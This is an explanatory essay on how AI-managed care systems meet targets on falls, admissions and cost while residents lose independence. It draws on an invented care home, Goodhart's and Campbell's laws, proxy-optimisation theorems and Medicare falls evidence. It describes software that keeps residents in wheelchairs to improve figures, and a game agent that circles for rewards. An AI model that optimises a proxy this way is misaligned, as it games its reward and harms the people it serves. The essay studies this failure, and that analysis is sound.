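# Choosing what to measure: how AI-managed systems can score well on productivity, health and safety while people lose independence

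## What does it mean to score well while losing independence?

Organisations that care for people, employ them or serve them mostly judge their own work by a few indicators, which are quantities recorded to assess how well a system is doing. These usually cover output, cost, health outcomes and accidents. Software now makes or steers many of the routine decisions that affect these indicators, such as shift schedules, care plans and the pace of work. An organisation or service run this way is an AI-managed system. No list of indicators covers everything that matters to people, and independence often isn't measured. Independence here means roughly how far people decide for themselves, manage without help and can refuse or change the arrangements they live under. It can decline while every indicator improves, even when all the records are accurate.

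### An invented residence

In this invented example, forty older people live in a residence. The local council pays for most of the places and decides each year whether to renew the operator's contract based on cost per resident, hospital admissions and falls. The operator buys software that writes the staff rota, plans each resident's care and sends instructions to the carers' handsets. The software keeps changes that coincide with better figures and drops the rest. Nobody has told it to restrict anyone. In the four weeks before the software starts running, the residence records 14 falls, 6 hospital admissions and a weekly cost of £1,240 per resident.

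For the first week the software only collects data. In the second week it finds that most falls happen in the corridor to the dining room, in the half hour before meals, among residents who walk there alone. It starts alerting a carer whenever one of these residents gets up from a chair, with an instruction to offer a wheelchair. The carers ask kindly, most residents accept, and falls drop within days.

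In week four, the software replaces the open breakfast, when residents could come down any time between seven and ten, with a single sitting at eight. The two kitchen staff are now needed for one hour instead of three. Everyone takes their morning tablets with food while a carer watches, which matters because missed doses had been putting residents in hospital. Costs and hospital admissions both fall.

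A man of 84 takes twenty minutes to do up his own shirt, with a carer standing by in case he loses his balance. A carer can do it for him in six, so in week six the care plan is changed to allow only six minutes. In week eight, the residents lose the small kitchen where they made their own tea, because a woman scalded her hand there last winter and went to hospital, and their tea now comes round on a trolley.

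In week ten the man asks to walk to breakfast again. His carer can depart from the plan only if she enters a reason and the manager approves. The manager, who answers to the operator for the number of falls, refuses. The residents' committee, which used to decide mealtimes, asks for the old breakfast hours back. It learns that the software sets the timetable and that nobody in the building can change it.

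At the end of week twelve, the operator reports its figures for the last four weeks: 6 falls, 3 admissions and £1,130. The figures are correct, and the council renews the contract. The following Monday, the software is down for a day and the carers go back to the old routine. Of the nine residents who used to walk to the dining room by themselves, four still can.

The council's three figures are targets as well as indicators. A target is an indicator that people are rewarded or penalised for, or that a system is built to raise or lower. Hospital admissions are also a proxy, an indicator that stands in for something valued but hard to measure, in this case the residents' health. The fall count is less of a proxy, since preventing falls matters in itself. The walk down the corridor, the choice of when to eat and the committee's say over the timetable are omitted goods, which are things people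 value that no indicator in use records.

### Are these the numbers that real homes use?

There are good reasons to count falls. They account for 40 per cent of hospital admissions from care homes, according to *Reducing falls in care homes*, ARC East Midlands' summary of publicly funded research in England. The ambulance call-outs alone cost the National Health Service more than £41 million a year.

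Sellers of monitoring software report their results in similar terms. Inspiren's *Solera Senior Living Achieves Major Gains in Safety and Care Outcomes* (2026) gives the vendor's own figures for ten months at one memory-care residence in Las Vegas: 48 per cent fewer falls, 54 per cent fewer hospitalisations, staff response times cut by half and occupancy raised to 93 per cent. Another vendor's announcement, *Sensi.AI Expands Care Intelligence Platform to Senior Living Communities* (2026), describes independence as the one thing older people "truly crave", but the averages it gives for its customers cover hospitalisations, caregiver retention and how long residents stay.

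Six care homes in Dorset, in the south of England, put sound and motion sensors in bedrooms. Aletihad's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يعزز الطمأنينة ويقلص المخاطر في دور الرعاية*, a newspaper article relaying the BBC's reporting, gives the council's results for five of them. Falls went down by 49.2 per cent, ambulance calls by 63.7 per cent and hospital transfers by 79.3 per cent. A council official also said that residents slept better because staff made fewer routine checks at night.

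None of this shows that anyone in those homes became less independent, and better sleep is a real gain that the headline numbers don't include. But homes can reach the same numbers in very different ways. Inspiren's product alerts staff when a resident leaves a bed or a chair. The carer who responds can walk alongside her or sit her down again, and the fall count may improve either way. The programme that ARC East Midlands describes reduced falls by 43 per cent in a randomised trial, using a risk checklist, practical guidance and staff training, but a home that kept its residents in their chairs might report a similar reduction.

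### What the residents lost

Independence covers several things, which are worth distinguishing because each can change without the others. An organisation that tracks one may miss changes in the rest.

Autonomy means choosing among real options according to one's own values. Before the software came, residents who disliked company could eat at half past nine, and those who thought walking was worth the risk of a fall could walk. They no longer have either option. The wheelchair is officially optional, but the care plan is based on residents accepting it, and the one man who asked to walk found that he needed the manager's permission.

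Unaided ability is what a person can do when the system is switched off. The Monday without software gave a rough measurement of it, showing that five of nine people could no longer walk to the dining room. Nobody can restore this ability by changing a setting, as they could the breakfast hours. After ten weeks in a wheelchair, a person's legs need months of exercise to recover, if they recover at all. In the meantime, the wheelchair looks like the right decision because these residents would fall without it.

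The last thing residents lost was the power to refuse or change the system. A resident now needs a manager's signature to turn down the plan, and the committee has no one to argue with about breakfast. While residents still had this power, they could have reversed the other changes early, when a few complaints would have been enough.

People can have some parts of independence without others. A woman who cannot move her legs, but who hires her own carers and tells them what to do and when, has little unaided ability and a great deal of autonomy. A fit man in a care home with a rigid timetable can do a lot unaided but has little autonomy. Some of the forty residents may like the single sitting and the tea trolley, and might have voted for both. If they did, their autonomy is intact, but their ability to manage without the arrangement will decline just as fast.

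### Gamed proxies and omitted goods

Two different problems can leave people worse off even when an organisation meets its targets, and discussions of measurement often treat them as one.

One is the gamed proxy, a figure that misleads readers about what it was supposed to track. Suppose that carers in the residence start to log some falls as "assisted to the floor", a category that the council does not count. The fall figure goes down, but residents fall as often as before. Or suppose that staff keep seriously ill residents in bed at the home when they belong in hospital. The admissions figure is then accurate, but it is no longer a guide to health, which is what the council wanted it for.

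The other failure is the omitted good. In the residence as first described, the report was correct that falls were rarer, fewer people needed hospital, and care was cheaper. Readers would have been right to conclude that residents were safer, but the system harmed residents in ways the report did not measure. This is the failure that allows an AI-managed system to score well while people lose independence.

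In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English health service, Bevan and Hood (2006) made the same distinction. They pointed out that a central authority that reads "targets met" cannot tell which of four situations it faces unless it knows how the people who produce the figures behave. The table shows their four situations alongside the invented residence.

| Behind "targets met" | In the residence | What a check of the records would find |
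|---|---|---|
| All is well | Falls are rarer and residents walk as much as before | Nothing wrong |
| Performance is unacceptably poor where nobody measures it | Falls are rarer because residents no longer walk | Nothing wrong |
| Staff hit the target and miss the point | Admissions are lower because ill residents stay in bed at the home | Correct counts, and sicker residents |
| Someone has manipulated the data | The fall count is lower because carers relabel falls | Counts that do not match the incident notes |

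The first two rows have the same entry in the last column. An auditor can catch relabelled falls by comparing two sets of notes, but has nothing to compare when the measures leave out something valuable, such as independence.

Bevan and Hood also explain how such goods come to be missing. They argue that governing by targets relies on synecdoche, in which a part stands for the whole. An authority has good measures for some of the things it cares about, crude measures for others, and no usable data for the rest. Targets also leave out whatever the authority ranked as less important to begin with. Independence in the residence could be missing because the council wants it but has no data, or because the council never made it a priority, and the contract alone would not show which.

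Researchers in this field define terms differently. Bevan and Hood's definition of "gaming" includes neglecting whatever the targets leave out, as well as meeting a target without serving its purpose. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, use the word more narrowly, for creative reporting that stops short of fabrication and is closer to tax avoidance than to tax evasion. Their classic example is a 1950s Soviet cartoon, perhaps apocryphal, in which a nail factory meets a target set in tons by making one gigantic nail. The tonnage is accurate but useless as a guide to how many usable nails the country has, so it is a gamed proxy.

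It can also be hard to distinguish gaming a measure from scoring well on it honestly while losing something it leaves out. English family doctors once had a target to see patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election, a voter told Tony Blair that, as a result, many local health bodies would not book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. Bevan and Hood count this as gaming. It is just as natural to say that the waiting times were honest but patients lost the chance to book for next week, which nobody had thought to measure.

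### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement about how measures change when they become targets comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation. Each chose the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income in cash terms. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked for many years at the Bank of England, recalled in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he proposed as a law that any regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, lists his paper on British monetary management as the first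 to refer to the law. Goodhart later wrote that he meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and that it rested on limited observation.

His explanation was that people who know about a target adjust their behaviour to meet it, and that the authorities may look away when they do, because they also want to claim success. But the regularity can also break down without any trickery. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, imagines a government that notices that births follow wedding ring sales and restricts those sales to slow population growth. Couples then marry without rings or have children without marrying, so the sales figures no longer predict births, even though they are accurate.

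Two decades later, *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (Hoskin, 1996) restated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The version most people quote appeared the following year in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

All of these wordings of the law describe a proxy that has been gamed, or at least one that no longer tracks what it was meant to measure. They don't fit the residence very well, because the fall count there was a good measure of falls before it became a target and still is.

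On a looser reading, Goodhart's law does apply. If the council took its three figures together as a stand-in for residents living well, then the link between the figures and living well has collapsed, as the law predicts. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on general-purpose AI, reads the law this way, applying it to goals with features missing from the proxy, which an optimiser may degrade without limit for tiny gains in its score. It also applies the law to loopholes, such as the one found by a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and circled endlessly to collect checkpoint rewards without finishing the race. This wide reading is defensible in theory, but it hides a practical difference that matters to someone who has to fix the residence. The cure for a gamed proxy is a better measure of the same thing, and counting falls better will not bring back the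 walk to breakfast.

### Campbell's law

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, argued in 1976 that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

Campbell's claim about corrupting the indicator again concerns gamed proxies. His examples include police departments under pressure over their clearance rates, the share of crimes they solve. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. The claim about corrupting the process goes beyond gamed proxies, and one of his examples resembles the residence. When an employment office rated its staff by how many people they placed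 in jobs, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help. Every recorded placement could be genuine, but the number did not distinguish the people who lost out from anyone else.

So Campbell's law covers the gamed proxy and part of the omitted good, while Goodhart's law, read strictly, covers only the proxy. Both men were thinking of people under pressure, with budgets, jobs or reputations at stake. That fits the manager who refused the man his walk. But the wheelchairs, the single sitting and the six-minute shirt came from a program that had no reputation to protect and was instructed only to lower three numbers.

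## Why does an optimising system run down what its indicators leave out?

A program with nothing to gain can still run down people's independence. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020), by two computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. It proves that, under certain conditions, a system that increases some goods as far as possible must reduce the others. Those conditions matter as much as the result, because a real care home may not meet them.

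### A model of limited resources

The model starts from a list of attributes, which are the features of the world that a person cares about. Each is a number, and higher is better. Four are enough for the residence: productivity (here, a low cost per resident), health, safety and independence.

No residence can increase all four attributes indefinitely, because money, staff time and floor space are finite. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this limit as a constraint function, C, which assigns a number to every combination of attributes. A combination is feasible only if C is zero or less. C increases whenever any attribute does, so raising one attribute leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute also has a lower bound, the worst level it can reach.

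The person's true utility, U, increases with every attribute. She cannot list everything she cares about, so she gives the system a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes. In the residence, the proxy is the council's three figures. The system then changes the world gradually, moving only through feasible combinations of attributes, until the proxy is as high as it can go. Changing the attributes missing from the proxy has no effect on the score, and the model does not assume that the system is hostile to them.

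Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy that the system optimises. As optimisation continues, true utility rises, levels off and then drops below its starting point. The same happens with any other pair of attributes in the proxy.

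### The residence in numbers

The same equations fit the residence. Productivity, health and safety each equal x, and I stands for independence. The resource limit is 3x² + I² ≤ 100, and the residence always uses all its resources. The recorded score is 3x, and the true value of life in the residence is 3x + I. Before the program starts, x is 4. The program then raises x as far as it can.

| x | Independence (I) | Recorded score (3x) | True value (3x + I) |
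|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.2 | 12 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 5.5 | 3.0 | 16.5 | 19.5 |
| 5.77 | 0 | 17.3 | 17.3 |

The recorded score rises in every row. Between x = 4 and x = 5, residents lose 2.2 units of independence but gain 3 units of everything else, so they are better off. In the next step they gain 1.5 units and lose 2, and in the last they gain 0.8 and lose 3. Once x passes about 5.6, residents are worse off than before the program began, although the council's figures are the best it has ever seen.

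Because the terms in the limit are squared, each extra unit of a good uses up more of the limit than the one before. This is realistic for preventing falls. A carer can prevent many falls with little effort by walking beside the few residents who are most unsteady, but preventing the last few falls may require keeping everyone seated.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the early gains by sensitivity, their term for how much true utility changes when an attribute receives slightly more of the available resources. In the residence, sensitivity equals 1 divided by twice the attribute's level. At the start it is 0.125 for safety and 0.069 for independence, so residents benefit when the program moves resources from independence to safety. At x = 5 both figures are 0.1, and after that independence has the higher sensitivity. Their Theorem 3 generalises the early result to cases where the proxy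 contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities and the system takes no more from the others than it needs. Near the starting point, any increase in the proxy also increases true utility, so an operator's report of early success may well be accurate.

The later losses depend on how much people value independence. The table gives it the same weight as each of the other goods. For someone who values it half as much, the true value rises from 15.6 to a peak of 18.0, then falls to 17.3. The program still continues past the peak, but this person would prefer the end to the beginning.

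### Why the program doesn't stop at the best point

Theorem 1 shows that if such a system settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lower bound.

Suppose the program chose a plan that left residents with some independence above the minimum. Taking away a little more independence would free staff time, which could be used to prevent another fall. The new plan would be feasible and score higher, so the original plan could not have had the highest score. The highest-scoring plan must therefore leave residents with only the minimum, which is why I falls to 0 in the table instead of stopping at 5.

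Recording more goods reduces the damage, but the program still runs down any good left out of the score. If the council recorded only one of the four goods, the program would raise that one to 10 and reduce the rest to 0, for a true value of 10. The true value would be 14.1 with two goods recorded and 17.3 with three. It would be 20 only if the score included all four, equally weighted.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that Theorem 1 is unsurprising and that the final state may not even be bad. People may be glad to give up something they barely value. Theorem 2 covers the cases where the losses must eventually outweigh the gains. For any level of true utility u, however low, a system that fully optimises an incomplete proxy will end with true utility no higher than u if two conditions hold.

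One condition is that, for every choice of u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The condition rules out goods that people can exchange at a constant rate forever. Suppose that giving up one unit of independence always gained one unit of safety, and that residents valued the two equally. The total value would then stay the same however far independence fell. Given some technical assumptions, the condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, because returns diminish or costs rise.

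The other condition is that at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

The following argument shows why the two conditions are enough. Among the feasible states worth at least u, compactness guarantees that one has the highest proxy score. Reducing the missing attribute slightly in that state frees resources to raise a recorded one, which raises the score. The new state scores higher than every feasible state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. A system that pushes its score this high must therefore also be in a state worth less than u. The argument fails if the missing attribute is already at its lower bound, because it can't be reduced any further.

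Independence in the residence cannot fall below 0, so the true value stops falling at 17.3. If a rule kept independence at 4 or more, the program would stop at x = 5.3 with a true value of 19.9, which is better than the starting point. Any minimum between about 2.4 and the starting level of 7.2 would leave residents at least as well off as before, while a lower minimum would leave them worse off.

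### When the optimiser is a person

Almost thirty years earlier, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a version of this problem with a worker in place of the program. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, they asked how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts when the employer can measure only some of them. They begin with the dispute over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and teach only the basic skills in the test.

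In the model, a worker divides her effort between tasks and receives a fixed wage plus a set bonus for each unit of measured performance. The bonus encourages her to work harder on the measured task. It also discourages her from working on the unmeasured task, because she gives up some bonus for every hour she spends on it. If she cares only about her total effort and not about how she divides it, even a small bonus will lead her to put all of it into the measured task.

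Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a contractor who renovates a house. The owner can easily check whether he finishes on time, but not how courteous he is or how much care he takes over details. They assume that the job is worthless to her if he takes no care. They prove that the best contract, among those that add a constant rate to a fixed wage, pays no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The proof relies on the assumption that people enjoy work up to a point. On a fixed wage, the contractor does that much work and is willing to divide it as the owner asks. If she adds a bonus for punctuality, he puts all his effort into finishing on time.

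Most jobs are less extreme. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a formula for the best rate of bonus, which takes a simple form when the measure is exact or the worker doesn't mind risk:

bonus rate = B₁ − B₂ × d

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The term d is the amount of unmeasured work that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. (In the paper, d is a ratio of second derivatives of the worker's cost of effort.) Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If the worker drops half a unit of unmeasured work for each extra unit of measured work, the best bonus rate is 0.5. If she drops a whole unit, the best rate is zero, so the employer should pay no bonus even though the measured work is valuable and the measure is accurate.

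Holmstrom and Milgrom find some support for the theory in the American fast-food industry. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, kept at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue. Managers who ran restaurants for the same chains usually received no bonus linked to sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a manager with a large sales bonus would neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that belongs to someone else. Chains could also have other reasons for paying managers this way.

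Likewise, a carer on a flat wage loses no pay by waiting twenty minutes while the man of 84 buttons his shirt. If the operator paid her for each resident she dressed, she would have a reason to button it for him. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. The residence could employ one carer to follow the timed plan and another, on a flat wage, to accompany people who want to walk.

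*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), one of several recent papers that take up this theory for AI, applies the multitask result to the relationship between an AI system and its designer, where the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent. But weak rewards work differently on software. They help with people because most carers will do some good work that nobody pays them extra for, whereas a program that optimises a score does no such work unless it raises the score. Halving every weight in the score would not change which plan scores highest.

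### Kinds of Goodhart failure

Running down an omitted good is only one way that optimising a measure can backfire. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

Regressional failure happens because anyone who selects for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. A council that rewarded the care home with the fewest falls in a single month would partly be rewarding luck. Causal failure happens when someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between the measure and the goal, such as a teacher who raises her pupils' marks without teaching them anything. Adversarial failure requires another person with different aims, such as a carer who relabels falls to protect her job.

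The residence is closest to the remaining kind, extremal failure, in which optimisation creates conditions where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that people often simplify a measure by leaving out things that make little difference under ordinary conditions, but that can become important once someone optimises the measure. While every home let its residents walk to breakfast, the council could compare homes by their falls and lose little by ignoring independence. That changed when the program started reducing falls by keeping people in wheelchairs.

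### Do all goods compete for the same resources?

The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that taking away some independence always frees resources for a recorded good. In practice, it may do the opposite. Residents who walk keep the strength that helps to prevent falls, and those who can dress safely on their own need less of a carer's time.

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines the economic terms for this difference. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. Complements reverse Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice, because strong rewards for the measured task then help the unmeasured one too. If each extra unit of measured work leads the worker to do half a unit more of the unmeasured kind, d is −0.5 and the best bonus rate rises from 1 to 1.5.

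Complementarity also changes the result for the residence, but only a strong effect protects independence fully, because a system of this kind preserves independence only as far as doing so raises the recorded figures. Suppose each unit of independence adds half a unit to the recorded health figure, because residents who walk stay fitter. The recorded score becomes 3x + 0.5I, where x is now what the program achieves directly. This score is highest when x is 5.5 and I is 2.8. The program no longer reduces independence to 0, but residents still lose more than half of their independence. If each unit of independence added two units to the health figure, the program would raise independence slightly, from 7.2 to 7.6.

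The benefits of independence must also show up in those figures soon enough. The wheelchairs reduced falls within days, while the loss of strength took weeks. A program that compares each month's figures with the previous month's may never link the weakness to the wheelchairs. By the time residents' legs are weak, many of them no longer walk, so their weakness causes few falls for the council to count. Walking can therefore improve safety without that benefit affecting the program's decisions.

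Organisations with slack are another exception, because they can improve one thing without giving up anything else. Suppose the residence started at x = 4 and I = 6, which uses only 84 of the 100 units available. The program could raise x to 4.6 without lowering independence, which would raise the true value from 18 to 19.9. The English falls programme that relied on checklists, guidance and staff training may have worked this way, by making better use of time that staff already had.

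But nothing in the score makes the program use up the slack first. At x = 4.6, the recorded score is the same whether independence is 6 or 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a worst case in which the system does enormous damage to an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one, and the person's best response is to turn the system off immediately. They avoid this case by assuming that the system is efficient, meaning it never disturbs the world more than its gain in score requires. Real software may not meet that assumption. If wheelchairs and accompanied walks reduced falls equally well at the same cost, nothing in the three figures would lead a program to choose the walks.

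### Is it enough to put independence on the list?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that leave something out completely. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, re-examines when maximising a proxy does harm. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) say that Neth finds the earlier work insightful but too narrow, because a proxy can include everything people care about and still be simpler than their real values.

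Cross and colleagues study objectives that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. In one example, a system runs a restaurant and has accurate data on both meals served and customer satisfaction. Its score increases with both, yet the highest-scoring plan may be to buy the cheapest ingredients, serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction entirely.

Their Theorem 6.1 concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no good can increase unless another decreases. They prove that for any point on the frontier, even the one people like least, some objective that increases with every good will lead there. In the residence, the worst points on the frontier have one good at 10 and the other three at 0, for a true value of 10.

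A badly chosen weight does less damage than that but still matters. If the council added independence to the score at a tenth of its true weight, it could truthfully call independence one of its indicators, but the program would still finish with I at 0.6 and a true value of 17.9. That is better than 17.3, but worse than before the program arrived.

Cross and colleagues prove that such harmful objectives exist, but they don't estimate how often a designer would end up with one. The result also depends on the shape of the feasible region. For some shapes, which they consider unnatural, every objective of this kind leads to a good outcome. They do find one firm advantage in listing every good. The system will then head for the frontier, so it will not destroy independence when nothing else would improve.

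### How hard the system pushes

The theorems apply to a system that raises its score as far as possible, and most software falls well short of that. In the residence, a program too weak to push x past 5 would only help.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows formally that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will do worse than people already do without it, unless its designers provide an astronomical amount of information about what they want. But if they constrain the agent's capabilities enough, some imperfect proxy will improve on present performance, however little information they provide. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law.

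In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that whether excessive optimisation is merely useless or does harm depends on how rare very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. They also prove that harm is more likely when the distribution of gaps has a long tail, meaning that very large gaps are only fairly rare rather than extremely rare. Cross and colleagues also recommend limiting how hard a system optimises, for instance by having it choose from a top-scoring fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

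Weak optimisation doesn't always protect people. If the residence had started at x = 5.2, with independence already down to 4.3, even the smallest increase in the score would have made residents worse off. Small changes also add up, as they did in the residence over ten weeks. Residents are best off at x = 5, but the recorded score there is 15 and can still rise to 17.3, so an operator who has only that score cannot tell when to stop.

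## What happened when hospitals and care homes were judged on falls and injuries?

In the invented residence, a program moved residents into wheelchairs because the council counted falls and nobody measured how much residents walked. American hospitals came under similar pressure in 2008, when the federal government stopped paying the extra cost of treating patients injured in falls on the ward. Researchers have since learned a good deal about what happened to falls, alarms and restraints, but much less about how much patients walked.

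### The Medicare falls rule

Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers most Americans over 65, pays hospitals for each stay according to the patient's diagnoses. A complication used to move the patient into a better-paid category, so a hospital could charge more when someone broke a hip on the ward. Congress used the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005 to order a change, as Wald, Richard and colleagues (2012) explain in *Chief nursing officers' perspectives on Medicare's hospital-acquired conditions non-payment policy*. From 1 October 2008, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, refused the extra payment for eight complications it considered "reasonably preventable", including serious injuries from falls.

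According to Shorr, Staggs and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the Hospital-Acquired Conditions Initiative on Falls and Physical Restraints*, the sums involved were modest, but the rule still put staff under pressure. Calling these falls preventable was also controversial. Shorr and colleagues point out that falls depend largely on the patient's own condition and behaviour, and that a review of controlled studies of hospital prevention programmes had found no clear benefit. A nurse who knows of no proven way to make walking safer may ask the patient to stay in bed.

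Within a year of the change, three geriatricians warned that efforts to prevent falls could reduce patients' mobility, which they considered the more important goal (Inouye, Brown and Tinetti, 2009, *Medicare nonpayment, hospital falls, and unintended consequences*). Hebrew SeniorLife's *Limiting Patient Mobility in Hospitals May Do More Harm than Good* summarises a 2017 article in which Sharon Inouye, Matthew Growdon and Ronald Shorr argued that hospitals restrict patients' movement to avoid falls, although there is little proof that this works, and that patients go home weaker as a result. They suggested that helping patients to move might prevent more injuries in the long run, and wanted CMS to develop measures that reward mobility, such as supervised walks.

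Growdon, Shorr and Inouye cited a 2009 estimate that hospital patients spend over 95 per cent of their time in bed. The estimate dates from soon after the rule, so it can't show that the rule caused this. Patients probably spent long hours in bed before the rule too.

### How time in bed leads to lost function

Older patients often leave hospital less able to wash, dress and walk than when they arrived. *BOOSTing patient mobility and function on a general medical unit* cites research showing that this decline begins on the second day in hospital for patients aged 70 and over. It also describes low mobility as an independent predictor of functional decline, admission to an institution and death. KFF Health News' *'Fear Of Falling'* reports that older patients who walk as few as 275 steps a day in hospital are readmitted less often within 30 days.

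Such comparisons could exaggerate the harm, because the sickest patients both move least and recover worst. Kortebein and colleagues (2007) avoided this problem by studying healthy older volunteers, who stayed in bed for ten days. On average, the volunteers lost about 16 per cent of their knee-straightening strength and almost a kilogram of lean tissue from their legs. Few hospital patients lie still for ten days, but many are weaker than these volunteers to begin with.

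Patients can walk more in hospital without falling more. The Hospital Elder Life Program, which aims to prevent delirium, also encourages patients to get up and move. KFF Health News reports that a study of hospitals using the program found no recorded falls while staff or volunteers were helping patients to walk. But this help takes time, and staff on a short-staffed ward may find it easier to fit an alarm.

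### Did the rule keep patients in bed?

Barbara King, a nursing researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, studied how nurses responded to what she called "intense messaging" from hospitals about falls after the 2008 change. Shorr and colleagues note that some nurses reported responding by restricting their patients' movement more than before.

Staff and patients describe a similar pattern in *Risk factors for manifestations of frailty in hospitalized older adults*, an interview study that did not examine the payment rule. Some staff feared repercussions if a patient fell, so they were cautious about encouraging independence. Patients felt they needed permission to move around or go to the toilet alone.

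*Impact of the CMS no-pay policy on hospital-acquired fall prevention* (Fehlberg, Lucero and colleagues, 2017) used records from four hospitals to compare the use of bed alarms, sitters, room changes and physical restraints between 2005 and 2010. After the rule, the odds that nurses used a bed alarm were 2.3 times as high as before. Use of the other three practices did not increase significantly.

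Shorr and colleagues studied a much larger group of 2,862 nursing units in 734 hospitals. Between 2006 and 2015, falls decreased from 3.9 to 3.0 per 1,000 patient days, and falls with injury from 1.0 to 0.6. Both rates were already declining before the rule. After it, the yearly decline in falls increased from about 1.5 to 3.6 per cent, but the improvement in injuries was statistically clear only over seven years. The study had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the rule from that of other policies.

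Shorr and colleagues also checked whether hospitals had begun to tie more patients down, and found that the share of patients in physical restraints fell from 1.6 to 0.6 per cent, although the decline slowed in later years. This is evidence against the crudest version of the geriatricians' warning. But CMS treats restraint as an indicator of poor care, so hospitals had a separate reason to avoid it. The figures also count only patients physically restrained by staff or equipment, so they leave out a patient who stays in bed because a nurse has told her to ring the bell before getting up.

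Restraints, which CMS counted, became rarer, while alarms became more common in the four hospitals that Fehlberg and colleagues studied. The economic models of unmeasured work would predict roughly this pattern, but it doesn't prove that hospitals replaced restraints with alarms.

None of these studies measured how much patients walked before and after October 2008. There is good evidence that inactivity weakens older people and some evidence that the rule made nurses more cautious. It is plausible that the rule itself caused patients to lose function, but this is an inference.

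In *New Report on Assessing Mobility Has Experts Moving Toward Consensus*, the American Geriatrics Society called for regulators to shift their attention from falls to safe mobility and to consider a quality measure for it. CMS took some account of mobility in 2024, when it added an "age-friendly" measure that draws on a set of standards with four elements, one of which is mobility. Hospitals satisfy the measure by attesting to ten statements about how they organise care, which is easier than recording how far patients walk.

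### Do bed alarms prevent falls?

A bed alarm is usually a pressure pad that sounds or pages a nurse when the patient gets up. Researchers tested its effect on falls in an 18-month randomised trial of 27,672 patients at an urban community hospital. They paired 16 nursing units with similar fall rates, then randomly chose one unit in each pair to receive training and technical support for using alarms. The other units could still use alarms, but nobody encouraged them to.

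The training greatly increased alarm use. Nurses used alarms on 64 of every 1,000 patient days in the units with support and on fewer than 2 in the others. The researchers found no detectable difference in falls, injuries or the number of patients in restraints. The risk ratio for falls was 1.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.53, where 1 means no difference. The trial took place at one hospital and was slightly smaller than planned, so it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

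Later evidence is similar. A 2018 Cochrane review, summarised in *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty*, pooled two trials of alarms and found no significant reduction in patients' risk of falling. Yet alarms remain popular. *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls*, a review of research in hospitals and care homes, cites a study of 57 American hospitals in which 36 per cent of patients had one. Alarm use depended more on the unit's habits than on the patient's risk of falling.

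Considine, Berry and colleagues (2023) note in *Nurses' experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care* that alarms also made no difference to patients' functional status, fear of falling or quality of life in the trials. This complicates the case against alarms. If they do reduce patients' independence, the harm probably depends on how staff respond to them, and a trial that averages over many wards could miss it.

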